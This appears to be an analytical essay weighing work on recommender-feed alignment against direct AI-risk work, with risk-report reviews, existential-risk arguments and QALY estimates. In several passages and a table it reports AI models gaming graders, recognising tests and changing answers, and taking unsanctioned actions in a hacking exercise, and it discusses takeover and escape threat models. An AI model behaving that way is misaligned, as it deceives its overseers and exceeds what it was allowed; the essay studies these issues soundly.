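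As models take on more research and engineering, people have to judge more work they can't easily check. An expert may need days to check a large program, whereas a reader can assess a post in seconds, and training on hurried judgements rewards work that only looks right. Feeds have a mild version of this problem. Readers in the Copenhagen experiment misjudged which posts informed them, and nobody can judge the effect of a year's scrolling from one evening. However, the main proposals for solving the problem in frontier models, such as having two models argue opposite sides before a human judge, came from alignment research rather than from work on recommenders.

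### How well anyone can assess these risks

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that the company's models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment. Among its main claims are that the models probably have no strong hidden abilities, that the faults Anthropic knows about would do little harm, and that severe unknown misalignment across a model's behaviour is very unlikely. Anthropic acknowledges that it could be wrong, for example if models recognise tests more often than it believes, or if their abilities or tendencies change suddenly as they grow. It rated the risk "low", up from "very low" previously, as the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out.

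Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed this case for METR in October. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, rather than because of their training or Anthropic's safeguards. They considered the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Their review was fairly light and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing.

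This is reassuring about the models of July 2026 but much less so about their successors, because limited ability is a protection that weakens with each new model. In a second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automating AI research. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra argues more broadly that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control, and that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to do well on alignment benchmarks.

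Researchers can measure the effects of feeds well by running randomized experiments on thousands of people. Nothing similar exists for the risk that a future model will seize control, because nobody can repeat the situation thousands of times and count how often it happens. The stronger evidence about feeds is therefore not a reason to think that feeds are the more serious problem, though a risk isn't large just because it is hard to measure.

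In both fields, access is difficult because companies control the evidence. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and the models' unedited reasoning. Later that year, Anthropic gave METR extensive private data on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR was free to publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Similarly, readers of the 2020 Meta experiments could not tell from the published paper that Facebook had changed its ranking during the study. Experience of negotiating access, publication rights and disclosure with platforms may therefore be more useful to auditors of frontier models than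 any ranking technique.

### False confidence, dual use and partial alignment

Vendrov and Nixon also considered how their plan might make AI more dangerous. They worried that well-behaved feeds would create false confidence by reducing a useful distrust of AI, which in 2019 led people to resist it even in criminal sentencing, financial trading and medicine. Instead, juries and regulators have become more hostile to feeds, and people who trust AI have mostly learned to do so from chatbots.

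The underlying worry, that a method works until systems reach a certain level of ability and then fails, looks more serious than it did in 2019. The late version of o3 kept its promise 91% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. Anyone who tested it only under that condition would have thought it fairly trustworthy. But this kind of false confidence comes from tests of frontier models, so it is a weak reason to avoid work on feeds.

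Dual use is the more immediate danger. The formula from the Prosocial Ranking Challenge subtracts points for persuasion and toxicity, and changing the two minus signs to plus signs would produce a feed that promotes fearmongering and insults. The experiments by Piccardi and colleagues likewise worked in both directions. Vendrov and Nixon feared that companies would use better control over feeds to build more addictive products or to bury criticism of themselves. The Google system is a mild example of the first, since a model trained to be "aligned" with users makes them watch more. Better models of what each user wants carry more of this risk than outside audits do, because they could help a platform hold people's attention, while an audit would be of little use for that.

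Partial alignment corrects some of a system's faults but leaves one that is harder to see. A feed that suppresses distress would also suppress reports of a genocide, because some ideas can't be conveyed without upsetting people. Political positions that tend to upset people would lose their audience too. Users would have trouble noticing, because a calmer feed feels like an improvement. The trials so far show little sign of this, since the bridging feeds did not make people less informed, but no trial has run during an emergency in which people needed to be angry. The equivalent in frontier models is a system that is honest only when it predicts that its output will be checked. In feeds, at least, researchers can address the problem directly by comparing what a ranking removed with what it kept.

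The table lists the problems in the order of this discussion.

| Problem | Shared with feeds? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness to attack | Partly | Main chatbot methods came from image recognition and security; attacks through text now threaten both |
| Learning values from language | Yes, but methods flow towards feeds | Chatbots learned from text and written principles; feed experiments then used language models as raters |
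| Learning from scarce feedback | Yes, but methods flow towards feeds | RLHF began with simulated robots; it collapsed in Google's video recommender until the team changed the design |
| Communicating with people | Partly | Interpretability and conversation developed outside feeds; recommenders now borrow both |
| Understanding human factors | Yes | Recommender research on clicks and values informed chatbot studies; its wider influence is modest |
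| Pursuing the grader's approval | Hardly | A late o3 version without safety training broke a promise in 87% or 9% of runs, depending on what it believed the grader rewarded |
| Recognising tests | No | GPT-5.5 identified a test and adjusted its answer; a ranker treats tests and ordinary use alike |
| Cheating and overreach on long tasks | No | Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs of a hacking exercise |
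| Overseeing work people cannot check | Partly | Readers misjudge which posts inform them, but the main proposed methods come from alignment research |

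## Whether feeds make larger catastrophes more likely

Even if feeds do modest direct harm and offer few lessons for frontier models, someone whose main concern is the long-term future could still put feeds first, but only if they make an existential catastrophe more likely. The philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which includes extinction, a permanent dystopia, and a collapse from which civilisation never recovers.

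In the 2020 documentary *The Social Dilemma*, the campaigner Tristan Harris argued that social media algorithms pose an existential threat. In *Are social media algorithms an existential risk?*, Grimes (2020) invited effective altruists to discuss the claim. Pablo Stafforini, who had not seen the film, replied that many of the effects it reportedly covered, such as addiction and the spread of conspiracy theories, were terrible but did not seem to threaten humanity's future. Hoang disagreed, arguing that recommenders might become dangerous in themselves and might also make other dangers worse.

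### Recommenders as powerful maximisers

Hoang started from the orthogonality thesis, that an AI's intelligence and its final goals can vary independently. In the philosopher Nick Bostrom's standard illustration, a superintelligent system told to make paperclips kills everyone because people might switch it off and their bodies contain useful material. Hoang reasoned that anyone who fears such a system should fear the most sophisticated maximising algorithms, however trivial their goals. In September 2020, he thought these were recommender systems, which had received far more money and computing power than the language model GPT-3. If so, failing to see how a recommender could threaten humanity would be no more reassuring than failing to see how AGI could.

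A commenter named Linch objected that AGI can by definition do everything a recommender can do and more, so the case for fearing AGI must be at least as strong. Hoang clarified that recommenders might themselves become AGI, and that nobody should judge an algorithm's ability by how simple its task is.

Linch's reply settles which system would be more dangerous if both existed. In 2020 Hoang could still answer that only recommenders existed. But the orthogonality thesis implies only that a highly capable system could have a trivial goal, which is no reason to think that recommenders are highly capable because they have trivial goals and large budgets. A platform can spend a lot of money on scoring billions of posts quickly without producing a system that could plan to avoid being switched off. Hoang's guess about where the most capable AI would come from has also turned out wrong. Companies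 now build recommenders out of language models, so a dangerously capable feed would probably get its abilities from frontier research.

Another participant in Grimes's discussion, ofer, made a better case that did not depend on recommenders being the most intelligent systems. Very few companies could invest in feeds on Facebook's scale. Facebook's algorithm could show any post to any of three billion people, the company had a reason to maximise their time on the site over long periods, and outsiders might miss early attempts at deception. A catastrophic failure might therefore happen without a smaller one to alarm people first. These concerns are reasonable, but most of them now also apply to frontier models, which can do much more than choose posts.

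### Ord's idea of a risk factor

The other half of Hoang's case requires only that feeds make some other danger worse. Ord defines an existential risk factor as anything that raises the probability of an existential catastrophe or weakens our ability to respond to one. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on the term also defines its opposite, a security factor, which lowers the probability.

Ord borrowed the approach from public health. Researchers count deaths from cancer and heart disease separately, but they can also estimate how much total ill health would disappear if nobody smoked. Ord's main example is war between great powers. He estimates the total existential risk this century at about one in six, and thinks that removing the possibility of such a war might eliminate as much as a tenth of that risk, or 1.7 percentage points. War would then add more to existential risk than asteroids,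 supervolcanoes and all other natural risks combined, although it might never kill everyone by itself.

These figures are guesses, but they show what someone who calls feeds a risk factor needs to estimate. Almost anything that affects politics could raise existential risk slightly, so the claim means little without an estimate of how much feeds raise it.

*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) diagrams how existing AI might contribute to existential risk. In the diagram, social media can worsen pandemics and climate change, because responding to either requires the public to cooperate and agree on some facts. Social media can also damage political decision-making in general. If voters become more polarised, for instance, their representatives may refuse to compromise, and laws against serious dangers may not pass. The arrow to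 unaligned AGI starts from arms races between states in which developers neglect safety, so feeds could affect that risk only indirectly, by making politics worse.

The diagram contains no numbers, and Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen set out to find ways AI could raise existential risk, without weighing them against ways it could lower it. They tentatively judged that relations between states deserve particular attention, because these affect five of the six sources of risk they considered. They also took it as well documented that social media causes extreme polarisation and self-radicalisation, but these effects mostly did not appear in the later experiments on politics.

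### Attention and urgent problems

Hoang's own version of the argument is about attention. Hoang wrote that if everyone were preoccupied with political scandals during a pandemic much deadlier than COVID-19, the chance of containing it would fall sharply. Recommenders arguably distract billions of people, including the most talented, from the most pressing problems all the time. Hoang noted that Bill Gates had published 450 YouTube videos, presumably because he thought competing for attention was worth his time. Gates's videos are some evidence that attention matters, but they are not evidence that ranking misdirects it.

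*Are we dropping the ball on Recommendation AIs?*, a LessWrong forum post that Hoang commented on before publication, calls the neglected topics "mute news" and considers them a deeper problem than fake news. Its example is a report by the UN's climate panel that came out as the footballer Lionel Messi moved to Paris Saint-Germain. But newspapers and television also gave the transfer enormous coverage, so the example doesn't show that recommenders caused the neglect. Blaming recommenders for distraction has the same weakness, because email could also cause it.

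The feed experiments provide better but mixed evidence. Ranking reduced the amount of news in people's feeds on X, and Facebook users knew less about current events when reshared posts were removed from their feeds. But extra news in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge did not make people better informed. Nobody has measured whether feeds change how much people think about pandemics or AI.

For AI in particular, it is unclear even whether feeds raise or lower the risk. The LessWrong post says that recommenders spread excitement about ChatGPT far more widely than warnings about it, but gives no figures for either. It calls ignorance of AI risks among the public and policymakers a huge bottleneck. Engagement ranking favours emotional material, so it may also spread warnings that AI might kill everyone.

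### From worse information to worse decisions about AI

The same post describes a causal chain in which bad recommenders damage public understanding, which produces misinformed politicians with poor priorities, who then make catastrophic decisions about transformative AI (AI powerful enough to remake society).

Whether ranked feeds damage public understanding depends on what they are compared with, since a chronological feed on Facebook showed people more untrustworthy material than the ranked one. In Grimes's discussion, Stefan Schubert cited studies suggesting that people exaggerate the reach of fake news and echo chambers. Another commenter, Halstead, asked for evidence that citizens had become less knowledgeable since social media arrived. Grimes could offer only a survey of trust in institutions, which doesn't measure knowledge.

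Seven weeks of exposure to X's algorithm shifted certain political opinions, which gives some support to the step from public understanding to politics. The LessWrong post relies on the broader decline of democracies that began around 2012, when social media was spreading quickly. It acknowledges that this does not establish causation, and much else changed in those years. Its most hopeful example also counts against the chain, because it suggests that a country can improve its politics without first changing its feeds. Taiwan greatly strengthened its democracy after 2014, partly through online consultations with Polis, while its citizens continued to use Facebook and YouTube.

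The last step, from politics to decisions about AI, is the weakest. Feeds could change politics substantially without much changing the danger from AI. A few company leaders and officials make many of the important decisions, and they can consult researchers directly. Feeds could still influence them, since the officials answer to voters and many of these decision-makers read X, but the direction of that influence is hard to predict. A deadlocked legislature can pass neither a safety law nor subsidies for an AI race, and a well-informed public might want AI sooner because it could lead to new medicines.

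Suppose, generously, that bad ranking makes public understanding 20% worse, that a fifth of this harm carries over to politics, and that a fifth of the harm to politics carries over to decisions about AI. Those decisions would then be 0.8% worse. The numbers are invented, but an effect always shrinks along a chain when only part of it carries over at each step.

The post also suggests that feeds make an AI race more likely by inflaming conflicts between countries, and it cites the violence in Myanmar as evidence. But that violence took place within Myanmar, which has no part in the race. The main rivals are the United States and China, and China blocks Facebook, YouTube and X. Feeds may still have hardened opinion on each side, but the rivalry over chips and military power would exist without them.

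### Catastrophes that build up slowly

These objections are weaker if the catastrophe builds up from many small harms rather than a single bad decision. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) distinguishes decisive risk, in which a superintelligent system suddenly destroys or disempowers humanity, from accumulative risk, in which many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a shock causes an irreversible collapse. Kasirzadeh compares accumulative risk to climate change, in which individually trivial emissions add up to a significant total.

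The main illustration is a scenario set in 2040, when manipulation, insecure devices, surveillance, mass unemployment and the loss of basic rights have weakened society. A cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents and markets crash. Riots break out among people who no longer trust any source of information, and governments too busy with their own crises to cooperate drift into war. Feeds contribute to the manipulation. AI assistants built into recommender systems constantly pressure each person and adapt to how that person responds, so by the time of the blackout, people no longer share a common set of facts. But the attack itself doesn't depend on feeds, and the most effective manipulation comes from assistants far more capable than a ranking algorithm.

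Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity, but replies that the modern world is much more tightly connected, as COVID-19 showed when it disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is an awkward example, because the world also recovered, with vaccines that the same connections helped to produce and distribute. The accumulative hypothesis is still a good reason not to dismiss modest harms automatically. But it applies to every modest harm, so it cannot by itself show that feeds are a more pressing problem than insecure power grids.

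*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose control without a takeover or a collapse. It argues that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well largely because they depend on people. A government funded by taxes on wages needs productive citizens, and even a dictator needs soldiers who will obey. If AI does the work, generates the tax revenue and staffs the army, that dependence ends, and people could permanently lose their influence even if no AI set out to take it.

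Recommenders are an early example in this account. Companies have already used them, along with A/B tests, to make content more addictive, and human creators already cater to the quirks of ranking algorithms, much as they might later cater to AI audiences. But the driving force is the replacement of human labour and thought, which a perfect feed would not stop. Kulveit and colleagues hold that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions is not enough. Better feeds might help a little as a security factor if they made it easier for people to notice what was happening and act together. Kulveit and colleagues also warn that a state that can shape culture to protect its citizens gains power over how they understand the world, which is a reason to be careful about how governments regulate feeds.

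*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's team both assume AI progress will continue without interruption. The objection has some force against Kasirzadeh's scenario in particular, because a world with failing markets and power cuts might struggle to keep building data centres.

Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) never mentions feeds, but niplav, a participant in Grimes's discussion, saw a neat continuity between the two. In the first half, machine learning makes society much better at pursuing whatever it can measure. Trial and error can find the message that persuades Bob to vote for Alice, but not the one that helps him decide whether he should. For a while, people notice when a measure goes wrong and correct it. Eventually the systems become too complex for human reasoning to correct, and nobody can identify when control was lost.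 Engagement ranking closely fits the early part of this story, including the corrections, such as X's changes to its reply weights. But people can still make those corrections, and the catastrophe depends on much stronger AI making them unable to. Christiano's second half concerns systems that seek influence for themselves while appearing helpful, and nothing known about feeds resembles that.

### How size and timing affect the value

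The LessWrong post recommends this work to people who expect superintelligence to take more than ten years, a condition that recent forecasts of AI progress make harder to meet. Its author reasons that a change to recommenders needs time to improve society. A simple formula shows how much the delay matters:

reduction in risk = R × f × s

R is the probability of a catastrophe, here assumed to be 10%, Ord's estimate for unaligned AI over the coming century. f is the share of that risk that bad ranking causes, and s is the share of the benefit that arrives in time. Suppose a successful campaign takes three years to change the major feeds, and politics then improves steadily for ten years. If the danger comes after T years, s is (T − 3)/10, limited to between 0 and 1. The table shows how many catastrophes the campaign would prevent in 10,000 worlds like ours.

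| Share of the risk due to ranking (f) | Danger in 3 years | In 5 years | In 10 years | In 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 1 |
| 1% | 0 | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| 5% | 0 | 10 | 35 | 50 |

If the danger is five years away instead of 20, the campaign loses four-fifths of its value, and if it is three years away, the campaign loses all of it. Someone unsure of the date should average across the possibilities. With f at 1% and even odds of five or 20 years, the campaign prevents 6 catastrophes in 10,000 worlds, so a modest chance that the danger is far off preserves much of the campaign's value.

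The guess about f matters even more, because its plausible values differ by a factor of 50 and nobody has measured it. The bottom row would make ranking half as important, proportionally, as Ord thinks great-power war may be, which is hard to believe on present evidence. The middle row is close to the 0.8% from the invented chain, which left out the possibility that worse politics sometimes makes AI safer. All the rows assume complete success, so the figures are 100 times smaller for a donor who raises the chance of success by one percentage point.

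Faster kinds of work lose less to the delay. A commenter on *Are we dropping the ball on Recommendation AIs?* pointed out that the European team enforcing the Digital Services Act was understaffed, and that outsiders might help it detect violations. If enforcement could change feeds in one year instead of three, the middle figure for a danger five years away would rise from 2 to 4.

The post's author also argues, without relying on risk factors, that even someone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20% should care what society is like in the other 80% of cases. That is a fair point, but it rests on the direct benefits of better feeds, which must be weighed against the benefits of other ways to improve a future without such a catastrophe.

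## Comparing the two priorities with numbers

In 2019 Vendrov and Nixon estimated how much good would come from extra work on recommender systems. By their figures, direct work on AI risk would do much more. Both fields have changed so much since then that the comparison needs recalculating.

### Scale, neglectedness and solvability

Vendrov and Nixon used a method from 80,000 Hours, a charity that advises people on doing good with their careers. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* defines three quantities:

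- scale, the good that would come from solving the whole problem;
- solvability, the share of the problem that people would solve if they doubled the direct effort on it;
- neglectedness, which is higher when fewer people or dollars are already at work on it.

Together they give the value of one more person:

good per extra person = scale × solvability ÷ people already working

Health economists measure such benefits in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), each equal to one year of life in full health. Suppose a problem causes the loss of 1 million QALYs a year, 100 people work on it, and another 100 would solve a tenth of it. Each newcomer would then save an average of 1,000 QALYs a year. Dividing by field size accounts for diminishing returns, because the first people to enter a field usually take the best opportunities.

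The charity converts each quantity to a score, where two extra points mean ten times as much, and adds the scores. It is reasonably confident in a gap of four points between two problems and treats a gap of three or fewer as a close call.

The result also depends on how broadly each problem is defined. Malaria looks more pressing than global health as a whole because it is an especially promising part of global health. Similarly, "self-harm videos recommended to teenagers" might score better than "recommender systems", but comparing that narrower problem with all of AI risk would bias the result against AI risk.

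### The 2019 estimate

Vendrov and Nixon began with the time people spend on three services. Facebook's users spent about 1 billion hours a day on the site in 2017, YouTube claimed more than 1 billion in 2019, and Netflix counted 140 million. These add up to 2.14 billion, but Vendrov and Nixon used 2.4 billion, which divides evenly by 24 to give 100 million people using the services at any moment, or 100 million user-years a year. They then assumed that aligned recommenders would raise people's wellbeing by 1% during those hours, which would add 1 million QALYs a year. Nobody had measured the 1%, and it leaves out any effect on the rest of users' lives.

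For AI risk, Vendrov and Nixon relied on Wiblin's 2017 profile of the problem for 80,000 Hours. Wiblin put the chance of a serious catastrophe from machine intelligence within 100 years at 1–10%. This gave the problem a scale score of 15, equivalent to about 3 billion QALYs a year. Fewer than 100 people worked on the problem, with about $10 million a year, and Wiblin guessed that doubling the effort would reduce the risk by about 1%. Vendrov and Nixon assumed that work on recommenders would achieve 1–10% of that reduction as a by-product.

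| | Feeds: direct benefit | Feeds: spillover to AI risk | Direct work on AI risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual loss (QALYs) | 1 million | 3 billion | 3 billion |
| Share removed by doubling the work | Up to 100% | 0.01–0.1% | 1% |
| Annual gain (QALYs) | Up to 1 million | 0.3–3 million | 30 million |

Doubling the work on feeds would therefore gain at most 4 million QALYs a year, against 30 million for doubling direct work on AI risk. The comparison assumes that both doublings require about the same number of people, which was reasonable in 2019, when each meant adding roughly 100. But Vendrov and Nixon's scores allowed for as many as 1,000 people already working on feeds. In that case, doubling the work on feeds would require ten times as many people, and the advantage of AI risk work per added person would be ten times as large.

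The essay's published scores made the two priorities look closer. It gave recommender systems 20–23 points for the direct benefit and 23–26 for the spillover, while 80,000 Hours gave AI risk 27. However, a reduction of 0.01–0.1% scores only 0–2 points for solvability on the 80,000 Hours scale, and the essay had used 2–3. Correcting this lowers the spillover score to 21–25. Vendrov expressed "very low confidence that these numbers mean anything", and the essay estimated about a 30% chance that its whole model was badly wrong.

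### What would reverse the order

If the two doublings cost the same, direct work on AI risk does more good when

A × 1% × (1 − s) > H × d

A is the annual loss from AI risk, s is the spillover share, H is the annual loss from feeds, and d is the share of H that doubling the work on feeds would remove. The table sets d at 100%, the value most favourable to prioritising feeds, and changes one input at a time.

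| Input | 2019 value | Order reverses at | Range the essay considered possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wellbeing lost during hours on feeds | 1% | 27–30% | 0.01–100% |
| Spillover share (s) | 1–10% | About 97% | 0.1–90% |
| Annual loss from AI risk (A) | 3 billion QALYs | 100–110 million QALYs | None given |

A loss of 27% would mean that time on feeds is more than a quarter worse than it could be, and no experiment has found evidence of an effect that large. At the top of the essay's range, time on a feed would be no better than being dead. Feeds could do that much harm only if they also made the rest of users' lives worse.

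Such harm could be large. In the 2020 deactivation experiment, quitting Facebook or Instagram improved how people felt in general, not just while scrolling, by about 1% of the scale's range. Meta reported that more than 3.5 billion people a day were using at least one of its apps at the end of 2025. If they all lost 1% of a QALY each year, the total would be 35 million QALYs, enough to put feeds ahead of AI risk. But some of those people use only WhatsApp, which is mainly for messages, and 1% of a mood scale isn't necessarily 1% of a QALY. If ranking causes only a tenth of the platforms' effect, the total falls to 3.5 million QALYs, which puts AI risk ahead again.

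Vendrov and Nixon's spillover share, their guess that aligning recommenders would solve 1–10% of AGI alignment, can be read in two ways. Taken literally, it means removing 1–10% of the entire risk and gaining 30–300 million QALYs, at least as much as doubling direct work would gain. They instead counted 1–10% of the benefit of one doubling, which is a hundred times less. On the literal reading, 100 people working on feeds would do up to ten times as much for AI safety as 100 people working on AI safety. That was hard to believe in 2019, and it is harder now that chatbot developers have drawn so little on recommender research.

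The inequality supports Shah's advice that people who want to align AGI should work on it directly. For someone who cares only about AI risk, H is zero, and work on feeds is the better choice only if s exceeds 100%. One commenter on the essay suggested raising s by steering recommender research towards methods designed to work on much more capable systems too. If such a method became standard in the industry, many engineers with no interest in AI safety would help to improve it. An early success with a method that doesn't scale could prevent that. This is a sensible way to choose among projects on feeds, but it gives no reason to think that any of them would be better than direct work.

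### How the two fields have grown

Updating the estimated loss from feeds requires guessing how many hours people now spend on them. If each of Meta's 3.5 billion daily users spent an hour a day on its apps, that would be 3.5 billion hours a day, and YouTube, TikTok and others would add more. Suppose the total is now 10 billion hours a day, about four times the 2019 figure. If wellbeing is 1% lower during those hours, the loss would be about 4 million QALYs a year.

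It is hard to say how many people work on the problem. *Facebook says it has spent $13 billion on safety and security efforts* (Wagner, 2021) gives a figure of 40,000 employees in safety and security at Facebook alone, about 400 times Vendrov and Nixon's estimate of about 100 for the whole field. The spending may have fallen since. In *My First Guest Post*, Bellack mentioned a colleague's question about whether Meta had cut it by 30%, and doubted that the company would increase it again. But safety and security cover hacking, fraud and illegal posts, and 80,000 Hours counts only people who work on a problem directly. The number trying to change what feeds optimize for could still be near 100, or it could be several times that, since the Prosocial Ranking Challenge alone had about 40 collaborators.

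AI safety has grown since 2017, with funding growing faster than the number of people in the field. 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* estimates that about 1,000 people work on AI alignment and control, more than ten times the 2017 figure. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, from the largest funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), reports that its commitments to AI safety rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025, with more than $1 billion expected in 2026. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest for people seeking or giving grants, lists expected 2026 giving of $350 million from Longview Philanthropy, $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation and $100 million from Macroscopic Ventures. With smaller funders included, the expected total for 2026 is about $1.8 billion, or 180 times the 2017 figure, though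 many of the numbers are estimates and some grants appear twice.

That is still tiny compared with the industry. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts private investment in AI in the United States at $285.9 billion in 2025. But the value of an extra safety researcher depends on the size of the safety field, so the next table recalculates that value. It keeps the annual loss from AI risk at 3 billion QALYs and the benefit of doubling the work at 1%. For feeds, it assumes an annual loss of 4 million QALYs and 100 people who cost $100,000 each. All gains are in QALYs per year.

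| Work | Gain per extra person | Gain per extra $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| AI risk | 30,000 | 17,000 |
| Feeds, if doubling the work solves 100% of the problem | 40,000 | 400,000 |
| Feeds, if it solves 10% | 4,000 | 40,000 |
| Feeds, if it solves 1% | 400 | 4,000 |

The answer now differs for researchers and donors. A researcher would do more good by working on feeds only if doubling that field solved at least 75% of the problem, but for a donor the threshold is about 4%. Spillover barely changes this, because it adds at most a tenth of the AI figures to the rows for feeds.

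Vendrov and Nixon thought that about 100 more people would probably solve a large part of the recommender problem, perhaps all of it, within a few years. One commenter considered this too optimistic, because creators adapt to every change in a ranking. Later experience supports the commenter. None of the five rankings in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge detectably improved wellbeing, and the team could not make any platform keep them. So 100 more people are very unlikely to solve 75% of the problem. It is much less clear whether they could solve 4%. Removing the whole loss from services that account for 4% of the time people spend on feeds would be enough, for instance.

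The donor's threshold is also uncertain because the funding total overstates a single year's spending. Some of the 2026 grants cover several years, such as $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. If we instead use the roughly half a billion dollars that funders gave in 2025, the threshold rises to about 15%. It also rises if AI risk is greater than Wiblin assumed. At a 10% risk, the top of Wiblin's range, the charity's scale implies a loss of 10 billion QALYs a year. The donor's threshold would then be about 14% with the 2026 total, and even complete success with feeds would not be enough for a researcher.

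Future donors may find AI safety even more crowded. Semafor's *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* discusses a projection that new giving across all causes could reach about $40 billion a year if Anthropic and OpenAI go public.

### Whether advanced AI is still speculative

In 2019 someone could prioritize recommender systems over AGI simply because recommender systems existed and AGI did not. In 2015 the AI researcher Andrew Ng had compared concern about an AI takeover to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Forecasters have since come to expect AGI much sooner. According to 80,000 Hours, in 2020 the median forecast on the prediction site Metaculus was that AGI was 50 years away, and it later fell to five years. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the median forecast for when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people was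 2047, 13 years earlier than in the survey a year before.

Forecasters can all make the same mistakes, so evidence about what AI already does is more persuasive than forecasts. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude had led 26% of the company's research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, but it still matters for timing because AI that speeds up AI research could bring more capable systems sooner than past trends suggest.

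Researchers can also study some of the feared behaviour in existing models, including deception and attempts to exceed instructions, so work on advanced AI now has something to test. The catastrophe itself is still a forecast, and informed people disagree widely about it. The median researcher in the 2023 survey gave an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, a chance of at least 5%. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, puts the chance of extinction from AI within 30 years at 10–20%. But 80,000 Hours acknowledges that financial markets and mainstream forecasts still imply ordinary economic growth, which would be odd if most investors expected AI to transform the world soon.

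The benefit of safety work is the most speculative number in the comparison. Funding has doubled about seven and a half times since 2017. If each doubling removed 1% of the risk, the field's growth should have removed about 7% of it by now, but nobody can check whether it has. A shorter timeline could reduce the benefit of new research by leaving less time to finish and apply it, or increase the benefit because researchers can now test their ideas on systems much closer to the dangerous ones.

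### Counting only people alive today

80,000 Hours gives great weight to future generations, who would never exist if humanity died out. Many people reject giving them that much weight or are unsure about it, and some may prefer to work on feeds for that reason.

The charity says that reducing the chance of everyone's death by 1% is equivalent to saving about 80 million lives, even if future generations count for nothing. This is correct if 1% means one percentage point, since 1% of 8 billion is 80 million. But in the 2017 profile, the 1% is a share of the existing risk. If that risk is 10%, removing 1% of it lowers the risk by only a tenth of a percentage point and saves 8 million lives on average.

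Suppose the 8 billion people alive today have an average of 40 healthy years left, or 320 billion years in all. If they face a probability p of dying in an AI catastrophe within T years, the average annual loss is

320 billion × p ÷ T

| Chance that AI kills everyone | Average annual loss (QALYs) | Gain from reducing the risk by 1% (QALYs a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 3% over 100 years | 96 million | 1 million |
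| 10% over 30 years | 1.1 billion | 11 million |
| 10% over 10 years | 3.2 billion | 32 million |

The top row takes a middle value from the range in the 2017 profile. With those figures, someone who cared only about living people had no clear reason to prefer AI risk, because solving the recommender problem would also have gained about 1 million QALYs a year. The bottom row counts only living people and still matches the figure Vendrov and Nixon used. Because timelines are now shorter, the case for work on AI risk depends much less on a controversial view about future people.

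The AI safety field's larger size offsets some of this advantage. The middle row uses the low end of Hinton's estimate, and dividing its gain among 1,000 people gives about 11,000 QALYs per extra researcher. Work on feeds would match that if doubling the number of people doing it solved 27% of a problem that causes a loss of 4 million QALYs a year.

In all these figures, a small chance of an enormous benefit counts the same as a guaranteed benefit of the same average size. Someone who wants to be fairly sure of helping anyone might reasonably reject that. But this preference is a weaker reason to work on feeds than to work on malaria, because a project to change a feed is also likely to fail.

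### Replaceability and personal fit

The calculations assume that a newcomer adds to the work on a problem. One commenter on the 2019 essay doubted that this holds for feeds, because someone who takes a ranking job at a platform may just displace another candidate who is equally aware of the problem. The commenter was willing to reconsider if a survey found that many people in the field did not know about the risks to wellbeing. Another thought the most likely failure was that people would join large companies to improve their algorithms and gradually adopt the companies' goals.

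Companies might also align recommenders eventually without outside help, in which case outsiders can only make it happen sooner. Vendrov and Nixon expected this, and their middle estimate was that 10–30 people working for 3–5 years would bring alignment forward by three years. If aligned recommenders are worth 1 million QALYs a year, each person-year of that work is worth 20,000–100,000 QALYs, compared with about 300,000 for direct work on AI risk at the time.

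In their most optimistic case, one paper or prototype would start a rush of investment, as the image-recognition program AlexNet did for deep learning in 2012. Producing it would take one person 1–3 years and bring aligned recommenders five years closer, gaining at least 1.7 million QALYs per year of work. That would have been several times the gain from direct work on AI risk. In their most pessimistic case, extra effort would achieve nothing.

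Seven years later, large platforms still mostly rank for engagement. They evidently weren't going to fix the problem unprompted, which makes outside work harder to replace. But the delay also makes it less likely that a good demonstration would be enough to change them. Facebook, for instance, weakened its demotion of "bad for the world" posts even though the demotion had worked in its own test.

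Some alignment work on frontier models would also get done anyway, because companies need products that follow instructions. But skilled people seem scarcer than money in that field. Coefficient Giving reports that there are more promising projects than people to work on them, and it approved one $10 million grant 12 days after the first conversation. A capable researcher may therefore add more than the average in the table, and a small donor may add less.

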